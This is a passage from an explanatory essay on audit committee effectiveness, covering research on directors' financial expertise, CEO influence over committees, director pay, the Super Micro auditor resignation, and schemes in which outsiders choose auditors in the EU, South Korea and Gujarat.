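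Studies also disagree about where accountants are useful. DeFond and colleagues, Krishnan and Visvanathan, and the study of 1,590 appointments all found more benefit where governance was strong. But Szerwo found that the veteran partners mattered more at companies outside the S&P 500, which have fewer analysts and journalists watching them. He also cites a 2006 paper by Carcello, Hollingsworth, Klein and Neal in which accounting expertise reduced earnings management where other governance was weak. Some of the disagreement may arise because "governance" covers different things. An accountant does better on a strong board because she needs colleagues who will support her when she objects, but she is also more useful when fewer people outside the company are checking the figures.

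### Expertise without standing

An expert who spots a problem still has to get the CEO to act on it. Badolato, Donelson and Ege tested whether her ability to do so depends on her standing. They compared each committee with the CEO and CFO on three measures: how many other public company boards its members sat on, how many private company boards, and how many degrees they had from elite universities. A committee counted as having high relative standing only if its lead over management was above the median on all three.

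The study then examined accounting irregularities, meaning cases where US authorities alleged intentional misconduct or where a company settled a shareholder lawsuit over its accounts. The sample covered 29,074 company-years between 2001 and 2008, about 2.8% of which involved an irregularity. The share of experts on the committee had no relation to irregularities on its own, but where the committee also had high standing, more expertise went with fewer irregularities. Abnormal accruals showed a similar pattern, except that more expertise went with somewhat lower accruals even without high standing. Honest errors had no relation to expertise or standing, as one would expect if standing matters because it helps directors win arguments.

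Badolato and colleagues report that committees with high standing were 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity, a reduction of 18% to 46%. That overstates the effect of standing on a typical committee. The 0.5-point figure combines a 2.1-point increase in likelihood for high standing itself with a 2.6-point decrease for standing combined with expertise. They measured expertise as the share of members who are experts, so the full 2.6 points applies only to a committee made up entirely of experts. At the 2008 average of 59.5% experts, the same sum gives an increase of about half a point. The two effects cancel out when roughly four in five members are experts. This arithmetic is rough because the underlying model isn't linear. The safer reading is that adding experts seems to help on committees that management respects, and that well-connected directors without expertise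 don't seem to deter irregularities.

The pressure to appoint experts may also have reduced the committees' standing. Committees stayed about the same size, so the accountants who joined mostly replaced other directors. On average, the accountants sat on fewer other boards and had fewer elite degrees than the directors they replaced. The average committee's standing relative to management fell between 2001 and 2008. Badolato and colleagues suggest that the push for expertise may have left some committees less able to restrain management.

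Of the kinds of expertise they examined, only supervisory expertise, combined with high standing, was associated with fewer irregularities. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that supervisory experts did not help, but they were measuring accruals quality, which depends on many technical judgments to which a retired chief executive may have little to add. An irregularity usually involves a senior executive who is lying, and someone who has done that executive's job may be better at noticing it and less afraid to say so. If so, the commenters who wanted technical accountants were right about accruals quality, and those who wanted experienced business leaders were right about irregularities.

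Committees with high standing could still have fewer irregularities because prominent directors, who have reputations to protect, may avoid companies that look risky. Badolato and colleagues found no relationship between a company's predicted risk of an irregularity and changes in its committee's relative standing when members joined or left. This is some evidence against that explanation, but an experienced director may notice warning signs that a statistical model can't capture.

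### How an expert could change an audit

Suppose a company sells washing machines with a two-year guarantee and sets aside 4% of sales for repairs. The CFO cuts this to 3%, which adds $5 million to profit on sales of $500 million. The audit partner would have kept 4% but thinks 3% is within the acceptable range. She has to tell the committee that she and the CFO discussed 4% and that she prefers it.

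A committee without an expert may hear only that both figures are acceptable. An expert could ask how much the company has been paying for repairs, whether the machines have changed, and whether profit would have missed the forecast without the cut. The CFO may have good answers, but if he doesn't, the committee can back the partner. The expert's main effect may come before the meeting, because a partner who expects these questions has a reason to hold out for 4%, and a CFO who expects them may not try 3%.

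Researchers have observed only parts of this. Committee members ask their questions in private, and the evidence that experts ask better ones is mostly anecdotal, such as a consultant's remark in 2005 that the newcomers were "poking lots of holes". There is better evidence that experts back the auditor, though it is still indirect. When auditors find errors, management can decline to correct the ones it considers too small to matter, which accountants call waiving a misstatement. Keune and Johnstone (2012), as Szerwo summarises them, found that committees with financial expertise were less likely to let managers waive errors that were in fact material.

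The evidence on going-concern opinions is less encouraging, since accounting expertise on the committee did not predict them in data from after the Act. Nobody has directly observed an expert's presence deterring a CFO from trying a doubtful figure. The finding on irregularities is consistent with deterrence, but also with other explanations.

An expert can also make the rest of the committee less diligent. In a 2004 survey of audit committee members by an institute run by KPMG, nearly two thirds saw a risk that members would defer inappropriately to the designated expert. The chairman of Enron's audit committee was a former accounting professor, and his colleagues might well have deferred to him. Under the safe harbor, the other members keep their full duties, partly to address this problem, but a legal duty doesn't make them confident enough to disagree with an expert.

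### Would a mandate have done better?

Requiring every audit committee to have an expert would have made little difference under the SEC's definition, at least among large companies, since more than nine in ten S&P 500 boards named one within about a year anyway. Few companies want to tell investors that nobody on their audit committee understands accounting well enough. The SEC acknowledged this pressure when it gave companies time to prepare because disclosing the lack of an expert could harm them. The disclosure rule therefore works much like a mandate, but it lets a small company that can't find a suitable person go without one.

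A mandate with the narrow definition would have changed who sits on audit committees more, but it is doubtful that it would have improved the accounts. The early studies suggest that it would have, while Szerwo's later and much larger sample suggests that requiring accountants now would bring little benefit. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* argues for letting each company choose its own mix of safeguards, which seems right if an accountant's value depends so much on the rest of the board.

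The main problem with the broad definition is that investors learn very little from the label. Both a retired audit partner and a retired chief executive can qualify, and in 2004, 13% of the large companies in a PwC study gave the label to every member of the committee. Investors can look up each director's career in the company's filings, and a company that relies on "other relevant experience" has to list that experience. But a company does not have to say which of the five attributes its expert is strong in, or how she acquired them if she qualified by one of the other routes. Requiring companies to disclose this would cost them almost nothing and would make the label easier to check.

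### Lawyers and cybersecurity specialists

Audit committees now oversee more than accounts, so the question of who is qualified to serve now extends beyond financial expertise. Researchers have applied the methods of the accounting studies to lawyers. For example, *Legal Expertise on Corporate Audit Committees and Financial Reporting Quality* (Krishnan, Wen and Zhao, 2011) compared accruals in 2003 and 2005 at Russell 1000 companies with and without lawyers on their audit committees. This method works because any influence lawyers have on financial reporting should show up in the accounts.

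Cybersecurity is where a new expert might be most useful, since audit partners say many committees rely on the auditors themselves to teach them about it. In March 2022 the SEC proposed a requirement closely modeled on Section 407, under which companies would have had to name any director with cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the requirement from the final rule in July 2023. Companies therefore had no push to appoint cybersecurity specialists like the one that brought accountants onto audit committees after 2003, and researchers have no standard label that would make the specialists easy to count.

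Even with the label, the specialists' work would be hard to judge. Outsiders can see from a restatement that somebody missed an error, and the SEC and the courts publicly identify frauds. But a company that reports no breach may have excellent defences or may not have noticed the intruder yet.

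## When does a formally independent committee still defer to the chief executive?

The retired airline executive on the software company's board passes both federal tests of independence. But the CEO may have proposed her for the board after they met through a charity. The company may pay her partly in share options, which are worth more when reported profits please investors. She learns about the business mainly from papers the CEO's staff write, and she has perhaps ten days a year to read them. All of this is legal, but any of it could make her slower to side with an auditor against the CEO.

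Accounting researchers describe such a committee as independent in form but not in substance, and they look for whatever makes its members defer.

### Who picks the directors

Before the Act, a strong CEO could openly have allies on the audit committee. *Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity*, which uses data from that period, reports that boards with stronger CEOs were more likely to put insiders and other interested directors on the committee. Those committees also tended to meet less often.

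The reforms removed insiders from audit committees and barred CEOs from the nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board, but they could not stop CEOs from talking to its members. In a 2013 study by Cohen and colleagues, 73% of the directors interviewed said that CEOs influenced the choice of audit committee members. In a 2014 study by Clune and colleagues, 53% of the directors said that CEOs had significant influence on the nomination of new directors. This influence isn't necessarily improper, since a CEO has to work with the board and may know good candidates.

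Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, tested whether CEOs' influence weakens audit committees. They used 21,039 company-years from 2006 to 2017 and scored each CEO's power from five sources: formal position, voting shares, experience, prestige, and social ties to members of the nominating committee. Companies with powerful CEOs were less likely to appoint accounting experts to the audit committee.

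Companies with powerful CEOs still appoint accounting experts to their audit committees, but less often. Bedford and colleagues report that an appointment is 23% less likely under a CEO at the 75th percentile of power than under one at the 25th. That reduction is relative to an average chance of 13%, so it comes to about three percentage points. Among 100 average companies, roughly ten would appoint an accounting expert in a given year instead of 13.

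A CEO who wants to reassure investors can accept a financial expert on the audit committee who is unlikely to cause trouble. Warren Buffett, then head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, complained in 2020 that CEOs prefer "cocker spaniels" to "pit bulls" as directors. Bedford and colleagues counted an expert as effective if she had experience, high status and no social ties to the CEO. Companies with powerful CEOs had fewer of these experts. When they did have accounting experts, they were less likely to make one the committee's chair. Where the experts were less effective, powerful CEOs also seemed to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts.

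The pattern could instead arise because good accountants turn down jobs under domineering CEOs to protect their reputations. If so, they should be more willing to work under a powerful CEO when the company is respected or faces little risk of lawsuits. They should also leave powerful CEOs more often, or demand higher pay to work with them. Bedford and colleagues found none of these patterns.

The tests are indirect, since nobody records which experts declined an invitation, and resignations don't include them. The finding on social ties is more persuasive. The CEO's ties to the nominating committee were an important predictor of whether the audit committee had accounting experts, as one would expect if CEOs were influencing the people who select candidates.

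### The same committee under two CEOs

A CEO can also weaken a committee whose members he had no part in choosing. Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, combined ten characteristics of each CEO into an index of power. Every company they studied had a fully independent audit committee, so they compared committees by financial expertise and treated weaknesses in internal controls as a sign of poor monitoring.

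These results suggest that a company with a weak CEO and an audit committee of four independent directors, two of them financial experts, should have fewer control weaknesses than a similar company whose committee has only one expert. With the same four directors under a more powerful CEO, the expected gap between the companies is smaller. Beyond a certain level of CEO power, the second expert is associated with no reduction in control weaknesses.

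The two experts know as much accounting as they did before, so the difference is presumably whether they hear about a problem in time and whether anyone acts when they object. This fits the earlier finding that more expertise went with fewer accounting irregularities only on committees with high standing relative to management. The agreement is more reassuring because the two teams measured both power and failure differently. Lisic and colleagues also found that CEO power mattered more where the CEO was making more money by trading the company's shares, and so had more to gain from weak oversight.

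Lisic and colleagues tested whether the CEO's involvement in choosing directors was driving their results and concluded that it was not. Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) had raised that possibility for restatements in *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*. If Lisic and colleagues are right, tighter rules on nominations would solve only part of the problem, because a powerful CEO can still withhold financial information from a committee he did not choose. A CEO can also do both, though Bedford and colleagues point out that withholding information takes sustained effort, while an appointment has to be influenced only once.

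Directors depend on management for information even when nobody is hiding anything. Audit committees meet infrequently, receive complex material secondhand, and include people who know less about the company's operations than its managers do. A committee that met eight times a year for three hours would spend 24 hours in meetings, less than a CFO works in half a week. The CEO can influence such a committee without lying to it, because whoever writes the agenda and the papers largely decides what it will discuss.

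### Friends and advisers

The legal tests cover money and control but not friendship. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, studied listed US companies from 2004 to 2008 and separated the CEO's friendship ties to audit committee members from ties through "advice networks", which are closer to professional contacts. Friendship ties came from voluntary activities outside work, such as belonging to the same elite club or charity board. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2014), almost 40% of about 2,000 companies had committees with social ties to the CEO, and nearly half the members of those committees had such a tie.

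Companies whose audit committee members had friendship ties to the CEO bought fewer audit services and managed their earnings more. Their auditors were less likely to issue going-concern opinions or to report weaknesses in internal controls. Advice ties did not seem to be harmful.

The four results support one another. Because earnings management is also higher, the fewer going-concern opinions are less likely to reflect healthier companies, and the fewer reported weaknesses are less likely to reflect better controls. Plausibly, a friendly committee approves a smaller audit, and the auditor, expecting little support in a dispute, finds and reports less. But the companies chose these directors, and a CEO who surrounds himself with friends may run a looser company in other ways. The friends on the committee could be a symptom of that rather than the cause of these results.

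Carrier Management (2013) quotes the study as concluding that committees of this kind "offer little to no monitoring at all". That is stronger than the results justify. Companies with friendly committees did worse on average, but a committee can monitor too little and still do some monitoring.

Lisic and colleagues treat fewer control weaknesses as a sign of a good committee, while Bruynseels and Cardinaels treat fewer reported weaknesses as a sign of a bad one. Both can be reasonable, because a weakness becomes public only if it exists and somebody reports it. An expert on the committee might therefore lower the number of reported weaknesses by getting problems fixed, or raise it by getting them reported. Under a powerful CEO, experts who get no visible results may still be finding problems that the company does not fix.

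### Pay in shares and options

The Act does not say whether a company should pay its committee members in cash, shares or options. Yu (2011), in *Is Audit Committee Compensation associated with Restatements?*, summarises work by Engel, Hayes and Wang, who found that companies whose financial reporting needed more monitoring paid their committees more in fixed sums and less in shares and options. Total pay also rose substantially after the Act.

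Companies seem to believe, or at least act as if they believe, that equity pay makes a director a worse monitor of the accounts. An experiment by Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, which Yu also describes, supports this view. Participants playing audit committee members were most objective when they received no pay tied to shares. They preferred accounts that were too aggressive when their pay depended on the interests of current shareholders, who gain from a high price now, and accounts that were too cautious when it depended on the interests of future shareholders, who would rather buy at a low price.

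Yu's own results concern voluntary restatements, which were more likely when options made up more of the committee's pay and less likely when cash did. Share awards made no difference. An option pays out only if the share price rises above a set level, so its holder gains from an inflated price but, unlike a shareholder, doesn't bear the full loss if the price later falls. Investors also reacted badly to option pay, and more so when the restatement was severe.

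Companies choose how to pay their directors, so cause and effect are again hard to separate. But if, as Engel, Hayes and Wang found, the companies most in need of monitoring tend to pay in cash, cash pay should go with more restatements, and Yu found fewer. A more serious doubt is whether a voluntary restatement is a bad sign. Yu expected larger and more independent committees to be more willing to correct an error once someone had found it. If he was right, some companies with few restatements may have left their errors uncorrected.

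### Super Micro and its auditor

Super Micro Computer, a server maker, lost its auditor, EY, in 2024 in a dispute over whether its board was independent of the CEO. EY had taken on the company in March 2023 and had not yet issued an audit report, according to Moomoo's summary of the company's filing. In late July 2024, EY raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls. The board then appointed a new director and formed a special committee, which hired the law firm Cooley and a forensic accounting firm, Data Center Dynamics reported.

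EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor on October 24, before the special committee had finished. In a resignation letter quoted by Capital Brief, it wrote that it could no longer rely on "management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and was unwilling to be associated with the financial statements management had prepared. EY had also questioned whether the company's oversight was independent of the CEO and other managers, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. Arthur Andersen's partners had kept their doubts about Enron to themselves, but because of the rule on auditor changes, Super Micro's investors could read EY's doubts within days.

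The company and its special committee both disagreed with EY. The special committee found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board and concluded that the audit committee had acted independently, as Fortune (2024) reported. It also found that the facts it had examined did not support the conclusions in EY's letter, according to the company's statement on TipRanks. It still recommended a new CFO and a new chief compliance officer.

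Neither side was neutral. The special committee had outside lawyers and accountants, but it was created by the board whose independence was in question. EY gave up a client's fees, which auditors don't do lightly, but it also avoided the legal risk of signing accounts it had come to distrust. EY published its reasons but not the evidence for them, so outsiders can't tell which side was right.

The inquiry cleared everyone, but CFO Dive reports that it also found the company had rehired people who resigned after an audit committee investigation in 2017, and that management had not promptly told EY or the audit committee. The committee may well have acted independently on everything it knew. An inquiry into whether directors deferred to the CEO can easily miss this problem, because directors can't object to something they haven't heard about.

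Super Micro hired the audit firm BDO in November 2024, blamed EY for its late financial reports and put the cost of the investigation at $18.6 million, according to Fortune (2025). The audit committee's chair, Tally Liu, later co-led a second internal inquiry, this time with the lead independent director, a former Deloitte audit partner. The inquiry followed a federal indictment over customer transactions, Fortune (2026) reported. The charges concern sales of restricted products, so they don't settle who was right about the accounts in 2024.

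### What a distant director would miss

Super Micro's committee would have benefited from more contact with the company. A director who knows nobody there learns only what its executives choose to show her. If she can phone the head of internal audit, or once worked with the audit partner, she may hear about trouble before it reaches the agenda. Enron's committee had almost no such contact with Andersen.

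*Audit committee effectiveness* (2007) is a case study that drew on direct contact with a committee's chair, the external and internal auditors and senior managers. It reports that the committee's impact depended on informal networks among these people. Christensen, Omer and colleagues studied committees that included a former partner of the company's own audit firm, a tie that seems to weaken independence. Those companies had better audits, and the auditor's effort was more effective. They were also less likely to dismiss the firm, which could mean that the former partner was protecting a good auditor or was loyal to old colleagues. The better audits make the first explanation more likely.

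But these contacts are with the auditors and the staff who know the accounts, while the harmful ties in Bruynseels and Cardinaels's data are friendships with the CEO. Their results on advice ties give the defence of closeness a little support, but they show only an absence of harm. Bedford and colleagues also counted the CEO's professional and educational ties to the nominating committee as a source of CEO power. A former colleague may therefore do no harm on the audit committee but, on the nominating committee, help the CEO choose audit committee members who won't challenge him.

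Bruynseels has suggested that regulators consider requiring companies to disclose social ties between top managers and board members. A company could then keep a director with useful connections, as long as investors could see them. Such a rule would work better for club memberships and charity boards than for friendships that leave no public record, so a CEO who wanted a friendly committee would soon learn to favor friends of the second kind.

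## Do auditors chosen by someone outside the company do better?

A CEO can influence who sits on the audit committee and what its members hear, so some reformers want shareholders, a regulator or an insurance company to choose the auditor instead. European law already gives shareholders a vote on the auditor, and South Korea's regulator has picked auditors for some companies since 1991. In India, researchers ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors at random.

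In theory, the hirer matters because an audit client becomes more profitable over time. A new audit firm has to learn the company's systems and check its opening figures. It often bids low to win the work and earns the money back in later years, when it can do the audit more cheaply than any rival. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, use this to work out when it pays an auditor to give in to a client:

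*q* > *p* × *R*

In this formula, *q* is the future profit from that client, *R* is the future profit from all the firm's other clients, and *p* is the probability that a scandal follows and drives the others away. Suppose *q* is $4 million and *R* is $500 million. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, giving in costs the firm $5 million on average, so it should refuse. If the chance is 0.5%, the average cost falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the client is worth, so giving in is more profitable.

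When management hires the auditor, an auditor who holds out against it risks losing *q*. An outside hirer who wants accurate accounts could make the same profits a reason to be honest, because an auditor who gave in to management would risk losing *q* along with everything else.

The formula treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker, which Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez think is often wrong. A partner with one big client gains a lot by keeping it and bears only part of the damage if the firm's reputation collapses. Andersen's worldwide reputation should have made it careful, but its Houston office depended heavily on Enron. Changing who hires the auditor does not by itself change how the audit firm rewards its partners.

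### Votes by shareholders

EU law requires shareholders to appoint a listed company's auditor, although countries may use another method that protects the auditor's independence. To give shareholders a real choice, a 2014 regulation normally requires the audit committee of a company changing auditors to hold a tender, recommend at least two firms and say which one it prefers.

Even when shareholders vote on the auditor, the company draws up the shortlist. Management took part in every step of the Dutch tenders that Vandennieuwenhuysen examined, and a CFO who likes both finalists loses little if shareholders pick the CFO's second choice. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez conclude that European shareholders at best ratify a choice that management or the audit committee has already made.

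They also argue that a shareholder vote can do harm where one family or investor controls the company, as is common outside the United States and Britain, because the people the auditor most needs to watch then choose the auditor. At Parmalat, an Italian food company whose accounting scandal broke in 2003, the controlling family had been diverting assets to itself, and the auditors failed to uncover it.

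EU limits on dismissal may protect auditors better than the vote does. A company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a disagreement over accounting, and must explain the dismissal to the audit regulator. But it can decline to reappoint an auditor whose term has ended.

In the United States, the shareholder vote on the auditor is usually advisory. More than 90% of companies in the Russell 3000 share index hold one, according to research that Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite. *Shareholder Voting on Auditor Selection, Audit Fees, and Audit Quality* (Dao, Raghunandan and Rama, 2012) compared US companies that held a vote with companies that didn't. Those that held one paid higher audit fees and were less likely to restate their accounts later.

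The result is encouraging, because higher fees may mean more work and fewer restatements may mean better audits. But companies decide whether to hold a vote, and boards that choose to hold one may also be careful in other ways. Shareholders almost always approve the auditor, so the threat of losing the vote probably explains little of the difference.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, has proposed that a regulator grade auditors, and that investors who together hold perhaps 10% of a company's shares be able to nominate a rival audit firm for a vote at the annual meeting. Coffee expects large funds to take part because they already follow general policies when voting on matters such as board diversity, and could adopt a policy of opposing badly graded auditors.

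Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that this would be enough. The big fund managers are clients of the four largest audit firms and may not want to antagonise them. The right choice of auditor also depends more on the company than Coffee suggests, because one firm may know banks better and another may know mining, and a passive fund has little reason to pay to find out which firm suits each company. A shareholder with most of the votes would decide the vote anyway.

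They would instead make controlling shareholders abstain, so that a majority of the remaining investors elects the auditor. A controller would be anyone with at least 30% of the votes, or with the power to appoint or remove directors who hold a majority of the board's votes. Shareholders acting together would count as one. This would remove the worst conflict at a company like Parmalat. As they admit, it would change nothing at companies with scattered shareholders, which include most large US companies.

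Researchers can't easily get real companies to let investors choose the auditor, but they can test the arrangement in a laboratory. In an experiment by Mayhew and Pike (2004), auditors compromised their independence less often when investors rather than managers hired and fired them. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, point out that a laboratory leaves out influences such as professional standards and loyalty to colleagues, and Mayhew and Pike acknowledged that they had simplified. Investors in the experiment also had a power that scattered shareholders rarely use. The result supports the theory that hiring power affects auditors, but it doesn't show that an annual vote would give shareholders enough of that power.

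### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea has tried both assigned and freely chosen auditors. Until 1984 the accountants' professional body assigned auditors to companies. Audits had a poor reputation, and people blamed the system for giving auditors no reason to improve. The country then let companies choose their auditors, but the reputation of audits stayed poor, and critics blamed competition among auditors for clients.

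In 1991 the financial regulator began to designate, or choose, auditors for companies that it thought needed a more impartial audit. Reasons for designation included heavy debts, an owner who also managed the company, restrictions on trading in its shares, and an earlier change of auditor for no acceptable reason. The regulator reconsidered each case every year. Once released from designation, a company could keep the designated auditor, return to its old one or hire a new one.

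The regulator ranked audit firms by a score based mainly on their size and companies by their assets, then paired them in order, returning to the top of the list of audit firms when it ran out. A company could hardly predict which firm it would get, so the auditor owed management nothing for the appointment. But the method did not directly account for whether the auditor knew the company's industry.

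Bae and colleagues studied 8,618 company-years from listed, non-financial companies between 1993 and 2008, of which 1,024 had a designated auditor. They found no consistent sign that designated auditors did better work. When the study controlled for differences such as company size and debt, designated auditors charged more and worked fewer hours, though data on hours began only in 2000. Companies with designated auditors had larger abnormal accruals in absolute terms and were no more likely to receive an unfavourable opinion.

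Bae and colleagues also checked for profits just above the previous year's, since companies that manipulate their figures often do so just enough to show an increase. Companies with designated auditors were less likely to report such profits, which suggests stricter audits. But they were also less likely to report profits just below the previous year's, which stricter audits should make more common.

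Kim and Yi (2009) studied the same scheme and found smaller abnormal accruals at designated companies than at companies the regulator had never designated. Bae and colleagues reproduced that result, but no longer found it when they added the designated companies' other years to the comparison. This suggests that Kim and Yi had measured a difference between two kinds of company rather than an effect of designation.

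Comparing a company with itself is usually better, but here the regulator often designated an auditor because something had gone wrong, and a company's accounts are probably messier in a bad year whoever audits them. Bae and colleagues adjusted for debts, losses and other visible signs of trouble. They argued that any remaining bias should favour designation, because troubled companies put the most pressure on auditors and so have the most to gain from an independent one. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a bias against designation.

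Designated auditors also had a reason to please their clients, who might keep them once free to choose. More than half of designation periods lasted only one year, and 53% of released companies did not change auditor straight away. To test whether this affected their results, Bae and colleagues separately examined periods longer than three years, the most that one designated auditor could stay, and got similar results. But an auditor can't know at the start how long a designation will last.

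*The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) is more favourable. It concludes that designation may improve audits at companies that try to manage their earnings, but calls for more research on the different ways of appointing auditors.

### Six years of choice, then three without

In September 2017, South Korea's parliament extended auditor designation well beyond problem companies, effective November 2018. An accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering prompted the change, Asia Economy reported in *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*. In *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017), the Financial Services Commission compared the change to a Korean version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

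A listed company, or a large unlisted one, may choose its own auditor for six years, and the government then appoints one for the next three, as Ji explains in *Four Years of Accounting Reform*. The number of companies in this periodic scheme rose from 220 in 2019 to 462 in 2020. Audit committees kept their role, with stronger authority over fees, hours and compliance with the audit contract, according to *A Periodic Auditor Designation and the Role of Audit Committee*.

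Companies complained mostly about the cost. The average audit fee at listed companies rose 82% between 2017 and 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. Designation can't account for all of the increase, because the same law also set standard audit hours and required auditors to examine internal controls. But a company with an assigned auditor has little power to negotiate the fee. In 2019 and 2020, designated auditors worked longer and charged more than auditors that companies chose themselves, so at least some of the extra money paid for extra work. Under the earlier scheme, by contrast, Bae and colleagues found higher fees but fewer hours.

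The Financial Services Commission paid the Korean Accounting Association to study the results of the reforms. The researchers found no clear improvement in audit quality, and companies complained about the cost of changing auditors so often, Asia Economy reported in *Dimmed Accounting Reform*.

The gains that did appear came mainly in the year before a company's designation, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. Abnormal accruals at companies due for designation fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, and their auditors tended to make more corrections to the accounts. The researchers found no evidence of better audits where the regulator had designated an auditor because a company failed financial criteria.

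One likely explanation is that the company and its outgoing auditor fixed problems in the accounts before a new auditor examined them. If so, much of the benefit came from the prospect of a second examination, and who picked the new auditor may have mattered less. A successor chosen by the company might have had a similar effect, though the company could have looked for a lenient one.

Kim and Kim reach a more positive conclusion, linking periodic designation to better financial reporting. They measure reporting quality mainly by earnings smoothing, or how much a company evens out its profits from year to year, and find that the effect depends on the auditor's characteristics. But because designation always replaces the old auditor, their comparison can't easily separate the effect of the regulator's choice from the effect of having a new auditor.

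### Random auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more truthful comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

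Plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

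*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the others to hire auditors as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random from certified firms that had volunteered. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, at the same spot in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there would be re-checks but not when.

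In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the re-checks and ranked the auditors by how much they had understated pollution. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges also re-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, and placed 73% of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard.

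The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass, which cut the excess of passes over the re-checks from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just under the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme therefore can't explain the change. This is unusually clean evidence that being hired by the plant can corrupt an auditor who is capable of honest work.

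The new rules also led plants to pollute less. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, some of which came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. They had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

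The share of readings that met the legal standard hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. The regulator rarely took its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, against plants slightly over the limit. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases. Accurate reports changed behaviour where someone was ready to act on them, and a better auditor alone can't guarantee that someone will.

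### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues can't tell whether random assignment, pooled payment, higher pay, re-checks or bonuses produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got all five. Testing each element in its own group would have required more than the 473 plants in the study. Any one element might also have failed on its own. An auditor with guaranteed pay and no re-checks could keep the money and also take a bribe. An auditor who faced re-checks but depended on plants for work would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

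Some evidence suggests that the bonuses and re-checks mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not introduce the bonuses at random, so something else at the start of the second year could have contributed. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants that had hired them directly, perhaps because they suspected they would face re-checks there too. The researchers call this result tentative.

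Korea's experience fits the same interpretation. Under the earlier scheme, the regulator picked the auditor, but the company still paid, the auditor could hope to be rehired, and nobody systematically repeated the work. That scheme produced no consistent gain. The gains under the later scheme came just before a new auditor was due to examine the books. The evidence from both countries suggests that having an outsider choose the auditor achieves little unless somebody also checks the auditor's work.

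The comparison between pollution audits and financial audits is loose. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading to find out whether the first was honest, but a second accountant who values a doubtful debt at $8 million when the first said $10 million may only have a different opinion. The Gujarat audits were also so bad at the start that they had a lot of room to improve. US auditors already face inspections by a regulator that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, so adding re-checks would probably improve their audits less.

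The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might learn to bribe the engineers who re-check them, a risk that Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though much of that depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage. The money in the central pool came from the study. A permanent scheme would need a levy, and the companies paying it would presumably lobby over its size and who managed it.

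### An insurer with its own money at stake

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed after Enron that insurers should hire auditors. A company would buy a policy that paid its shareholders if misstated accounts caused them losses. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and the company would publish its premium and the amount of cover. A company with doubtful accounts would have to pay more or go without cover, and investors could see which it had done.

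An insurer that chose the auditor would have a financial reason to choose well, because it would have to pay claims after a bad audit, while a regulator that assigns a weak auditor may suffer only some embarrassment. The insurer would also have reason to learn which audit firms are good at spotting trouble in which industries, which Korea's ranking by size ignored. It could also pay for its own re-checks.

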